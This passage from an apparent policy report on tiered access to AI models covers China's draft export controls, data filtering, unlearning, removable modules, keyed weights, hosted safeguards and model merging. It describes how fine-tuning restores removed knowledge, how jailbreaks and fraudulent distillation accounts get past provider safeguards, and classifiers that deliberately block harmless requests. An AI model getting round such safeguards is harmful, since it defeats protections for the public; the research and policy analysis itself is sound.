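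The top-ten criterion is relative, like a comparison with the best open model, but there are always ten models in the top ten, whether or not any of them is dangerous. If American companies released ten better models, a Chinese model could stop meeting the criterion even though its abilities hadn't changed. That makes sense if Beijing wants to protect a technological lead, but less sense if it wants to keep hacking tools away from criminals.

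Other parts of the draft do concern specific dangers. They would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The draft would also restrict agents above a set level of performance and ban exports of those built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

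The draft also sorts models by their training data. Companies could not export a large model trained on what the government calls "core data". They would also face restrictions on any model trained on "important data", even a small, harmless one. This part of the draft serves to protect state secrets rather than to prevent misuse.

Companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day the government published the draft. Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the government was still collecting public comments.

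The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is not stopping open model releases but is making clear that it could. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. The early approvals fit the Straits Times' reading better, though they do not show how officials would treat a model with much stronger hacking skills. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that observers have been predicting since January 2025 that China would turn towards closed models, and that open releases have continued.

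The consultation closed on 15 November. Foreign developers will notice little change if the final rules make licences easy to get. But if officials start refusing licences, people outside China could lose access to future versions of the best open-weight models, though they would keep the versions they have already downloaded.

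## Training a model so that it stays narrow

Releasing narrow models openly works only if they stay narrow after other people retrain them. Refusal training is too easy to undo, so researchers have tried four methods that are harder to undo: training on narrow data or cutting down a general model, filtering the training text, confining a topic to a removable part of the network, and locking a skill so that using it requires a secret rearrangement of the weights.

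### Removing knowledge and suppressing it

A model that fails every question on a topic may never have learned the topic, or may have learned it and then been trained not to show it. Unlearning methods, which try to erase a topic from a trained model, usually suppress the knowledge without removing it. One such method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that text on the forbidden topic disrupts its internal processing.

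O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether models lacked knowledge of biology relevant to weapons or only suppressed it. They fine-tuned several models on unrelated Wikipedia text. The models with circuit breaking soon regained the forbidden knowledge. The Wikipedia text could not have taught it to them, so it must still have been in the weights. Models that had never read about the topic scored no better than before.

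Even if a developer really removes an ability from a model, anyone can restore it by training the model on the right texts. At most, the developer can force an attacker to teach the subject from scratch. Each method is therefore best judged by how much data, computing power and skill it takes to restore the ability.

### Training on narrow data, or cutting down a general model

A model trained only on photographs of cassava leaves has learned no chemistry or English that someone could recover. Anyone who wanted to turn it into a chatbot would have to teach it almost everything, and it would be easier to download an existing chatbot. Training only on narrow data is therefore a good way to keep a model narrow when its task requires no other data.

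Narrow models are less common for tasks that involve language or reasoning. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models at mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking, and that most specialised models are general ones with some fine-tuning. A legal assistant built this way may be marketed as narrow, but its weights still hold most of the general model's knowledge.

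Michaud and colleagues used a toy problem to study why broad training might be necessary. They gave small neural networks strings of 64 ones and zeros. Only 16 positions mattered, and these were divided into four groups of four. In the easy tasks, the network had to say whether one group contained an odd or even number of ones. In the hard task, it had to do this for all 16 positions together.

None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task had learned it after two billion examples. When another 40 were also trained on the four easy tasks, 27 learned the hard one, most within 200 million examples. This is probably because a network can solve the easy tasks in its first layer and combine the answers in its second, so it never has to handle all 16 positions at once. If real skills build on each other in this way, a developer may have to train a model broadly even to make it a narrow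 expert. However, Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars don't first need training on internet text.

A developer could instead train a general model and then prune it, deleting the parts that the wanted task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron (a processing unit in the network) by how much the error on the wanted task changed when they switched it off, then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores. In toy networks that had learned two separate families of tasks, they deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving skill at the first family. A little retraining often restored some skill at the second family too. The skills for both families were spread over many of the same neurons, and the amount of overlap varied with the network's random starting weights.

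Extra training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero solved this in the toy networks, and the second family could no longer be recovered. The results for a real language model were less clear. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python code, which took less data than training a model of the same size from scratch or by distillation. However, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, when it should have done much worse if the skill depended on particular neurons.

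Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the pruned Llama had lost its other skills, which is what a regulator would most need to know. They also leave open whether narrow experts can be as strong as general models. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract a few of them, but that may be impossible if its abilities come from one unified way of thinking.

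### Filtering the training text

Filtering has a more modest aim. The developer still trains a general model, but first removes the text that would teach it one dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology, using public test questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their filter had three steps:

1. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
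2. A simple text search looked for those terms in every training document. About 92% of documents passed and went straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

In the strictest version, the team skipped the third step and deleted every document the search had flagged. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

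O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the hazardous questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. To attack the filtered models, the team trained them further on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance at the end, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

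This is the best result so far for an open-weight safeguard, but 10,000 steps is not expensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in computing. They treat it as enough to reverse the safeguard, although O'Brien and colleagues report that their models withstood it. Either way, the cost of computing will not stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede this and expect good data to be harder to get, since the public datasets and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to create.

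The filtered models could also still use hazardous information supplied to them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

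O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little in such cases, because people can use the search tool themselves. That is true for someone who only needs to look up a fact. But a beginner who has found a difficult paper may still gain a great deal from a model that can explain it and answer questions.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed abusive and toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime almost anywhere.

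### Whether filtering holds up in other models

Biological models are the most natural candidates for training-data filtering, and the developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 already rely on it. Maiwald and colleagues tested how durable filtering is by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting other proteins. Further training on the withheld data then restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even in the most expensive case.

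Most of the relevant protein data is public, so an attacker would not face the shortage that O'Brien and colleagues hope for. Maiwald and colleagues measured performance on viral proteins in general, not the ability to cause harm. Their result is still strong evidence against treating a biological model as safe to publish just because its training data was filtered. They suggest controlling access to the models or the data as well.

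More precise filters remove more of an unwanted capability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using ordinary medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

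Another approach is to make the model worse at the subject while it learns everything else. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them in one of every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting them. At about a billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of further training to catch up with an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone.

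The 20-fold gain is less impressive in absolute terms, because the model that had only been filtered caught up after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the models predicted medical papers, and a model may learn the style and vocabulary of a paper sooner than the facts. This may partly explain why their filtered model recovered so much faster than those of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested for correct answers.

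It is unclear whether larger models would be harder to restore. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more from larger models, but they needed a smaller share of their original training to recover. Among the protein models, Maiwald and colleagues found that larger ones needed a larger share.

Developers of production models already filter training data widely, according to Maiwald and colleagues. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that the leading developers who mentioned filtering gave no precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked that the filtering worked. Without those details, a regulator cannot give a model credit for a filter.

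### Putting a dangerous topic in a removable module

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps. A developer who wants to offer virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper way, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The team, mostly from the company AE Studio and working with Anthropic, adds a small module for each sensitive topic to every layer of the network. With four topics, the output of one of these enlarged layers is:

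output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

Here h is the layer's input, E₁ is the large general block and E₂ to E₅ are the four small modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

Ordinary training would spread virology through all of these weights. Gradient routing prevents this by controlling which weights learn from which text. (A gradient is the calculation that tells each weight which way to move.) In the main experiment it worked as follows:

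1. The developer labels each batch of training text as general or as belonging to one sensitive topic.
2. On general text, the general weights make the prediction and learn from it. In about a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module joins in, so that the general weights get used to working with or without the modules.
3. On virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn from only about half of these batches. The other modules stay off.
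4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module, and most of what the model learned about virology goes with it.

Letting the general weights learn from some virology text is a compromise between isolating virology knowledge and preserving the model's other abilities. In an experiment with children's stories, completely freezing the general weights during training on the sensitive topics gave the cleanest separation but made the model worse at the topics it was supposed to keep.

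Roland and colleagues measure what is left with a compute ratio. They train a baseline model on everything and record how its prediction error falls during training. Then they look up the point at which the baseline was as good at a topic as the model under test:

compute ratio = steps the baseline needed to match the model ÷ steps in the baseline's whole run

If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and matched the model's virology score after 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 for every topic the developer wants to keep and 0 for every topic the developer removes.

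The table gives the results for the children's stories, where topics such as alien encounters stood in for dangerous ones. In the LoRA method, the developer trains a general model without data on the sensitive topics, then trains a separate adapter for each topic. The last column shows the ratio after an attacker fine-tunes the model on a small sample of the removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after the attack |
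|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, with a separate model for each configuration | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

No method comes near 0 for the removed topics, since a model trained on no text about aliens still learns the general patterns of children's stories. GRAM almost exactly matches filtering. Performance on the unlearned topics returned almost fully after the attack, another sign that unlearning had only suppressed them.

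Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers. The four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA again came close to filtering, and an attack mostly reversed the unlearning. The attack used about half a million tokens for each topic, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, so withstanding it shows resistance to a casual attacker at most. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the ability.

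Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 configurations, which would take 16 separate runs with filtering. LoRA adapters can also be combined, but their performance generally dropped when several were on at once, while GRAM's performance stayed steady.

GRAM also worked better with poor labels, which any real developer would have. When the team hid the labels on half the training data, the compute ratio for removed topics was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through to train the general weights. With GRAM, all the modules are on for unlabelled text, and the module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb most of the virology.

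The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio for removed topics fell as the models grew. But the ratio is relative to a baseline that also improves with size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the bigger models are still better at the removed topics in absolute terms. A regulator who sets a fixed limit on how much a model may help with a weapon has to look at this absolute level.

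GRAM would fit tiered openness well if it worked at full scale. A developer could train one model, publish a copy with the sensitive modules deleted, and offer the complete version through structured access. The developer would need to protect the deleted modules closely, because a thief could reattach them to the published model. According to *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic doesn't use GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

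### Locking a skill with a secret key

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) publish all the weights, including those that hold the restricted skill. Their Tiered Language Models run normally for anyone who downloads them. Authorised users also receive a key, which lists parts of the network to swap with one another. Swapping these parts, which involves about 5% of the parameters, gives the model extra abilities.

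Rearranging a finished model in this way would wreck it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start:

1. Both arrangements learn from the same public text. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, which forces the public arrangement to rely on the other 95%.
2. The developer freezes that 95% and trains the swappable weights on the restricted material, with the key applied. A penalty discourages any change in what the public arrangement predicts.

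El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. These are too small to have dangerous skills, so the team locked harmless ones behind a key. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version's Spanish did not improve. After separate training to follow instructions, the keyed version won more than 85% of comparisons on a standard test, against about 15% for the public version. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

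The lock also withstood some attacks. Fine-tuning the public version on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half, and applying up to 90% of the correct swaps recovered almost nothing. An attacker could partly identify the swappable weights by their size, but would still have to work out which ones to swap.

These tests all concerned isolated facts, and El Feghali and colleagues did not try to extract the Spanish or the instruction-following. They offer no mathematical proof that the lock is secure and list several stronger attacks they have not tried. Anyone who publishes such a model has to accept the risk that, while copies exist, someone will find an attack that breaks the lock.

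An even simpler weakness is that the key can leak. The key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up less than 300 kilobytes, so one careless or dishonest user could post it online, and anyone with a copy of the model could then unlock the restricted skill. Filtering and GRAM avoid this problem because they leave the skill out of the public weights. Keyed weights are therefore a poor choice for anything that could cause mass harm. They make more sense for commercial secrets or licensed data, where a leak would be damaging but not catastrophic.

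### Which sorting rule these methods suit

Of these methods, only training on narrow data, and perhaps pruning, makes a model narrow. A chatbot that has lost its knowledge of virology can still write code, draft contracts and plan a journey, so a generality test would keep it in the closed tier. A hazard test could move it to the open tier if virology was the only concern. The other methods are therefore mainly useful to a regulator who sorts models by danger.

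Filtering the training data works better against some dangers than others. Knowledge about pathogens is found in a recognisable set of documents that a developer can remove. Hacking is harder to separate, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing code, and a filter that removed the first ability might damage the second. It is even less clear which documents a developer would delete to stop a model from making long plans or evading its overseers. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no way to separate abilities that overlap this much.

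The experiments are also far from the scale that matters. By the usual formula, training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, the largest that any of these teams trained from scratch, took:

C ≈ 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

This is less than a quarter of the training compute at which the European Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose, and roughly 1/200 of a plausible figure for Kimi K3. Larger models may be better at using the data a filter leaves in to infer what it removed.

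For now, a regulator should not admit a model to the open tier merely because its developer used one of these methods. Evaluators should put the finished model through the same worst-case fine-tuning as any other, and also test it with relevant documents in the prompt. If filtering or deleting a module worked, the model will score lower on those tests and can qualify based on its score.

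## What controlled access keeps and what it loses

A model that fails those tests belongs in the closed tier, where the developer keeps the weights and decides what each customer may do with the model. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 came without the hacking safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure could use it. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the hacking ones.

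Open release cannot sort users this finely, because everyone who downloads the weights gets the same abilities. Ordinary users also lose little on many tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the November 2026 versions score almost the same on a test of agents' scientific work, 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable. The difference comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

### Following a request through the interface

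Suppose a hospital engineer wants to use Mythos to look for flaws in the hospital's billing software. Anyone can open an ordinary account, but the hospital would have to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use Mythos. Vetting makes it harder for criminals to reach the strongest version, and it gives the provider someone to hold responsible. It offers less protection against an approved employee who turns to crime.

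Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the programme as serving teams that work on systems they are authorised to protect. A determined thief will ignore such a rule in the terms of use, but it may deter an engineer who is tempted to try the model on another company's network, and it gives the provider clear grounds for closing the account.

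Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse, then check the request and the model's answer. They can block an answer that the main model would have given, and they are the main protection against attackers with ordinary accounts. But an attacker might type the same request as the engineer, so the provider has to block some honest work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share must have been far higher for biologists, since Fable 5 passed most questions in their field to Opus 4.8.

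Some users get past the classifiers by wording their requests in unusual ways, which is known as jailbreaking. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

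Logging helps a provider look for attacks spread over many requests that each seem innocent. For this reason, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic at launch. Rate limits, which cap how much one customer can use the model, slow down anyone who wants to attack thousands of targets or collect answers in bulk.

If the provider finds an attack in the logs, it can close the account. The attacker loses access to the model but keeps its outputs, so any working attack software stays dangerous.

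The provider of a hosted model can also update its safeguards. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. A provider can also start out too strict and loosen the safeguards later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August change that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

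### The June 2026 order

Amazon's discovery also led the US government to intervene. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

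Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

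Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak justified the order. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the order withdrew one model for something people could still do with its rivals. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

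A government can restrict a hosted model to certain people only if the provider can tell who its users are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks could prevent another total shutdown, but they would make the interface more intrusive for everyone.

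### What users of open weights would miss

Controlled access draws the political objection that a few companies would control the best models. Users also cannot do everything through an interface that they can do with weights on their own computers. Three arrangements restore some of these lost capabilities. Fine-tuning interfaces let customers train their own version of a model on the provider's machines. The other two, which Seger and colleagues proposed, are freer access for researchers and downloads for vetted groups. The table shows how far each could replace an open release.

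| What users want | Ordinary interface | Fine-tuning interface | Researcher access | Vetted download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private use on their own machines | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deep changes to the model | No | Within the provider's limits | If the provider agrees | Yes |
| Study of the model's internal workings | No | No | If the provider exposes them | Yes |
| Experiments that others can repeat | Only while the model and safeguards stay the same | Only while the model and safeguards stay the same | If the provider preserves a fixed version | Yes, for others with a copy |
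| Continued use if the provider withdraws | No | No | No | Usually, unless the agreement or the law forbids it |

Privacy is hard to preserve because the provider needs records to detect misuse. Anthropic plans a partial remedy called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring checks prompts and answers stored on the customer's own systems, so Anthropic would not have to keep the records. This might satisfy many companies, but not a clinic that cannot let patient data leave the building, because the data would still have to reach the hosted model.

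Fine-tuning interfaces carry some of the risk of open weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through its fine-tuning interface. Özcan and colleagues note that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it. But the provider can test each customised version before letting anyone use it, and shut it down if problems appear later.

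Interpretability researchers need to see the numbers that pass through a network as it runs, so they can work out how it reaches its answers. An ordinary interface returns only the answers. A provider could let selected researchers see the internal numbers remotely, but it would then decide who may study its product and which experiments they may run, which is a poor arrangement for research that might embarrass it. Toh and Jain would require access for auditors and safety testers in their two upper tiers, which would take part of that choice away from the provider.

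Repeating an experiment is also harder when the provider can change the model's behaviour. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on Fable 5's capabilities in June 2026, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". When limits are hidden, a researcher cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the model or the limits.

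Even announced changes can make results hard to reproduce. A biology test run on Fable 5 in July could give different results if repeated in late August, because Opus 4.8 would be answering fewer of the questions. The provider could preserve the July version for researchers, but would then be running safeguards it had since replaced.

Letting vetted users download the model solves most of these problems, but the provider loses control over how it is used. A company with its own copy would still have had a working model on 13 June, although the order might have barred its foreign staff from using it. The developer would have to rely on the agreement to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. With vetting, the developer at least knows who received a copy.

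### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Unapproved people can still gain access to a model whose weights stay on the provider's servers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly afterwards. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents it had seen.

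Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that one member of the group that gained access to Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

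David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Lindner also said China must already have got access, but offered no direct evidence. Anthropic has since extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The extension helps more defenders repair their systems, but every new organisation adds people who could misuse their access or let someone else in.

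The word "leaked" is misleading here, because the reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. Anthropic could still shut the group out once it found out how they got in. If they had taken the weights, closing an account would not have stopped them from using the model.

### Distillation as a slower leak

Distillation lets a competitor learn from a closed model without getting its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, counting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could also reach, so per-account limits might have done little to prevent it.

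Other American companies and the US government have made similar accusations. Google reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models, according to Just Security. In September 2026, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's list. The agencies claimed that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

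The Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents, including Chinese academic papers, patents and company disclosures, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, in a report carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This is good evidence that the practice is widespread, though it does not prove each accusation against a particular company.

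The dispute is partly about whether distillation is wrong. Anthropic calls it a legitimate and widely used training method, but objects that these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It is also unclear how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal. White House official Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

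The main concern for tiered openness is that distillation could carry some abilities from the closed tier into models that anyone can download. Amodei notes that many of the companies involved publish their weights. Anthropic's classifiers now pass suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, which limits what a competitor can learn from Fable.

The filters on dangerous subjects should help too, since a competitor cannot train on answers Fable never gives. They help less with hacking, because it overlaps with the ordinary programming Fable does for customers. Distillation through the public interface is therefore likely to spread hacking ability more easily than specialised knowledge of viruses.

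## Rebuilding general capability from separately released components

Distillation copies abilities from closed models, but someone might also build a broad model without using the closed tier, by downloading several models that each qualified as narrow and merging them. Developers already merge models because it takes less compute than retraining one model on everything, and because it lets a hospital, for example, contribute a medical skill without sharing its patients' records.

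### Adding the changes together

The simplest technique is task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Suppose two teams fine-tune copies of the same base model, one for tax law and one for radiology. Call the base weights θ₀ and the specialists' weights θ₁ and θ₂. Anyone who has all three files can merge them:

1. Subtract the base from each specialist. The difference, θᵢ − θ₀, is a "task vector" that records what fine-tuning changed.
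2. Multiply each task vector by a number λᵢ, which sets how strongly that skill counts.
3. Add the results to the base.

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Here is the calculation for three invented weights, with both λs set to 1:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Tax specialist | 1.4 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Radiology specialist | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Change made by tax training | +0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
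| Change made by radiology training | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| **Merged model** | **1.4** | **1.7** | **−0.3** |

Only one specialist changed weight 1 and only one changed weight 2, so the merged model keeps both changes in full. Tax training lowered weight 3 and radiology training raised it, so the merged value is a compromise that matches neither specialist's. Researchers call this interference, and it is the main way merging fails.

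Combining specialist models' weights arithmetically needs no training data and very little computing power. The models must have the same architecture, so that every weight has a counterpart, and come from the same base model, so that corresponding weights have the same function.

Ilharco and colleagues tested merging on eight image-recognition tasks, using specialists fine-tuned from CLIP, a general image model. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and a merger of all eight kept 91.2%. The task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, so the changes for one task mostly had little effect on the others.

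### How merging breaks down

Language models are harder to merge. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, fine-tuned one copy of a small Qwen model on mathematics and another on code, then merged them. As they gave the code specialist more weight, the merged model's score on a mathematics test fell from about 85 to below 50, and no setting matched both specialists at once. They also merged a model that reasons at length with one that answers immediately. The merged model tended to do one or the other regardless of what the user asked for.

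Both problems eased when each specialist trained on a 70/30 mixture of the two kinds of data. Specialists therefore merge best when their developers have prepared them for merging, which unrelated developers releasing separate models would have little reason to do.

Heavy specialisation also makes a model harder to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that longer fine-tuning on language tasks raised the specialists' average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, while the merged models' accuracy fell by at least 2.4 points.

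*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) is the closest test of what someone could build from publicly available models. The researchers merged four open-weight base models and 12 published fine-tuned versions of each in various combinations, then ran 16 standard tests. Of six merging methods, only task arithmetic reliably helped, raising average scores by about 1%. Two newer methods did worse as the number of models grew. However, the study looked for gains in average ability, and someone who wanted two particular skills in one model might be satisfied with a merged model whose average was unchanged.

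Adding more specialists brings diminishing returns. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 10,866 merged models, with bases from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the average error followed a simple formula:

L = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

L is the merged model's error in predicting text, N is the size of the base model, and k is the number of specialists. A(N) sets how much merging can help, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, going from one specialist to five removes 80% of the error that further merging could remove, and going from five to nine removes only about another 9%.

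L∞(N) is a lower limit on the error, and it depends on the base model. Adding more specialists of the same kind cannot reduce the error below this limit, but starting from a larger base model can. Someone with a weak base model could not compensate by collecting dozens of specialists.

Companies nevertheless find merging useful. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had separate teams build specialist models and then merged them into a commercial model. Cohere controlled the base model and every specialist, so it could plan for merging them from the start.

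### Adding adapters to one base

An adapter stores only the change to a model, which makes it much smaller than a complete specialist. The common LoRA type represents the change to each large table of weights as the product of two thin tables:

W = W₀ + Σ λᵢBᵢAᵢ

W₀ is the original table, and Bᵢ and Aᵢ are the thin tables for skill i. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter whose thin tables are 16 numbers wide has about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many.

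Adding several adapters to one base model is task arithmetic with smaller files. The adapters can interfere with each other in the same way, as they did when Roland and colleagues combined LoRA adapters.

All the adapters must fit the same base, and they do nothing without it, so a regulator cannot test one by itself. The sensible test is to attach the adapter to its base, along with any other public adapters that people are likely to use with it.

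### Mixtures of separately trained experts

Averaging forces every skill into one set of weights. A mixture of experts avoids much of the interference by keeping parts of each specialist whole and choosing among them. Sparse models such as Kimi K3 have this structure, but their developers normally train all the experts together. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, trained them separately:

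1. **Branch.** They made three copies of Llama 2 7B, a general language model from Meta.
2. **Train.** They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia, using between 42 and 210 billion tokens for each.
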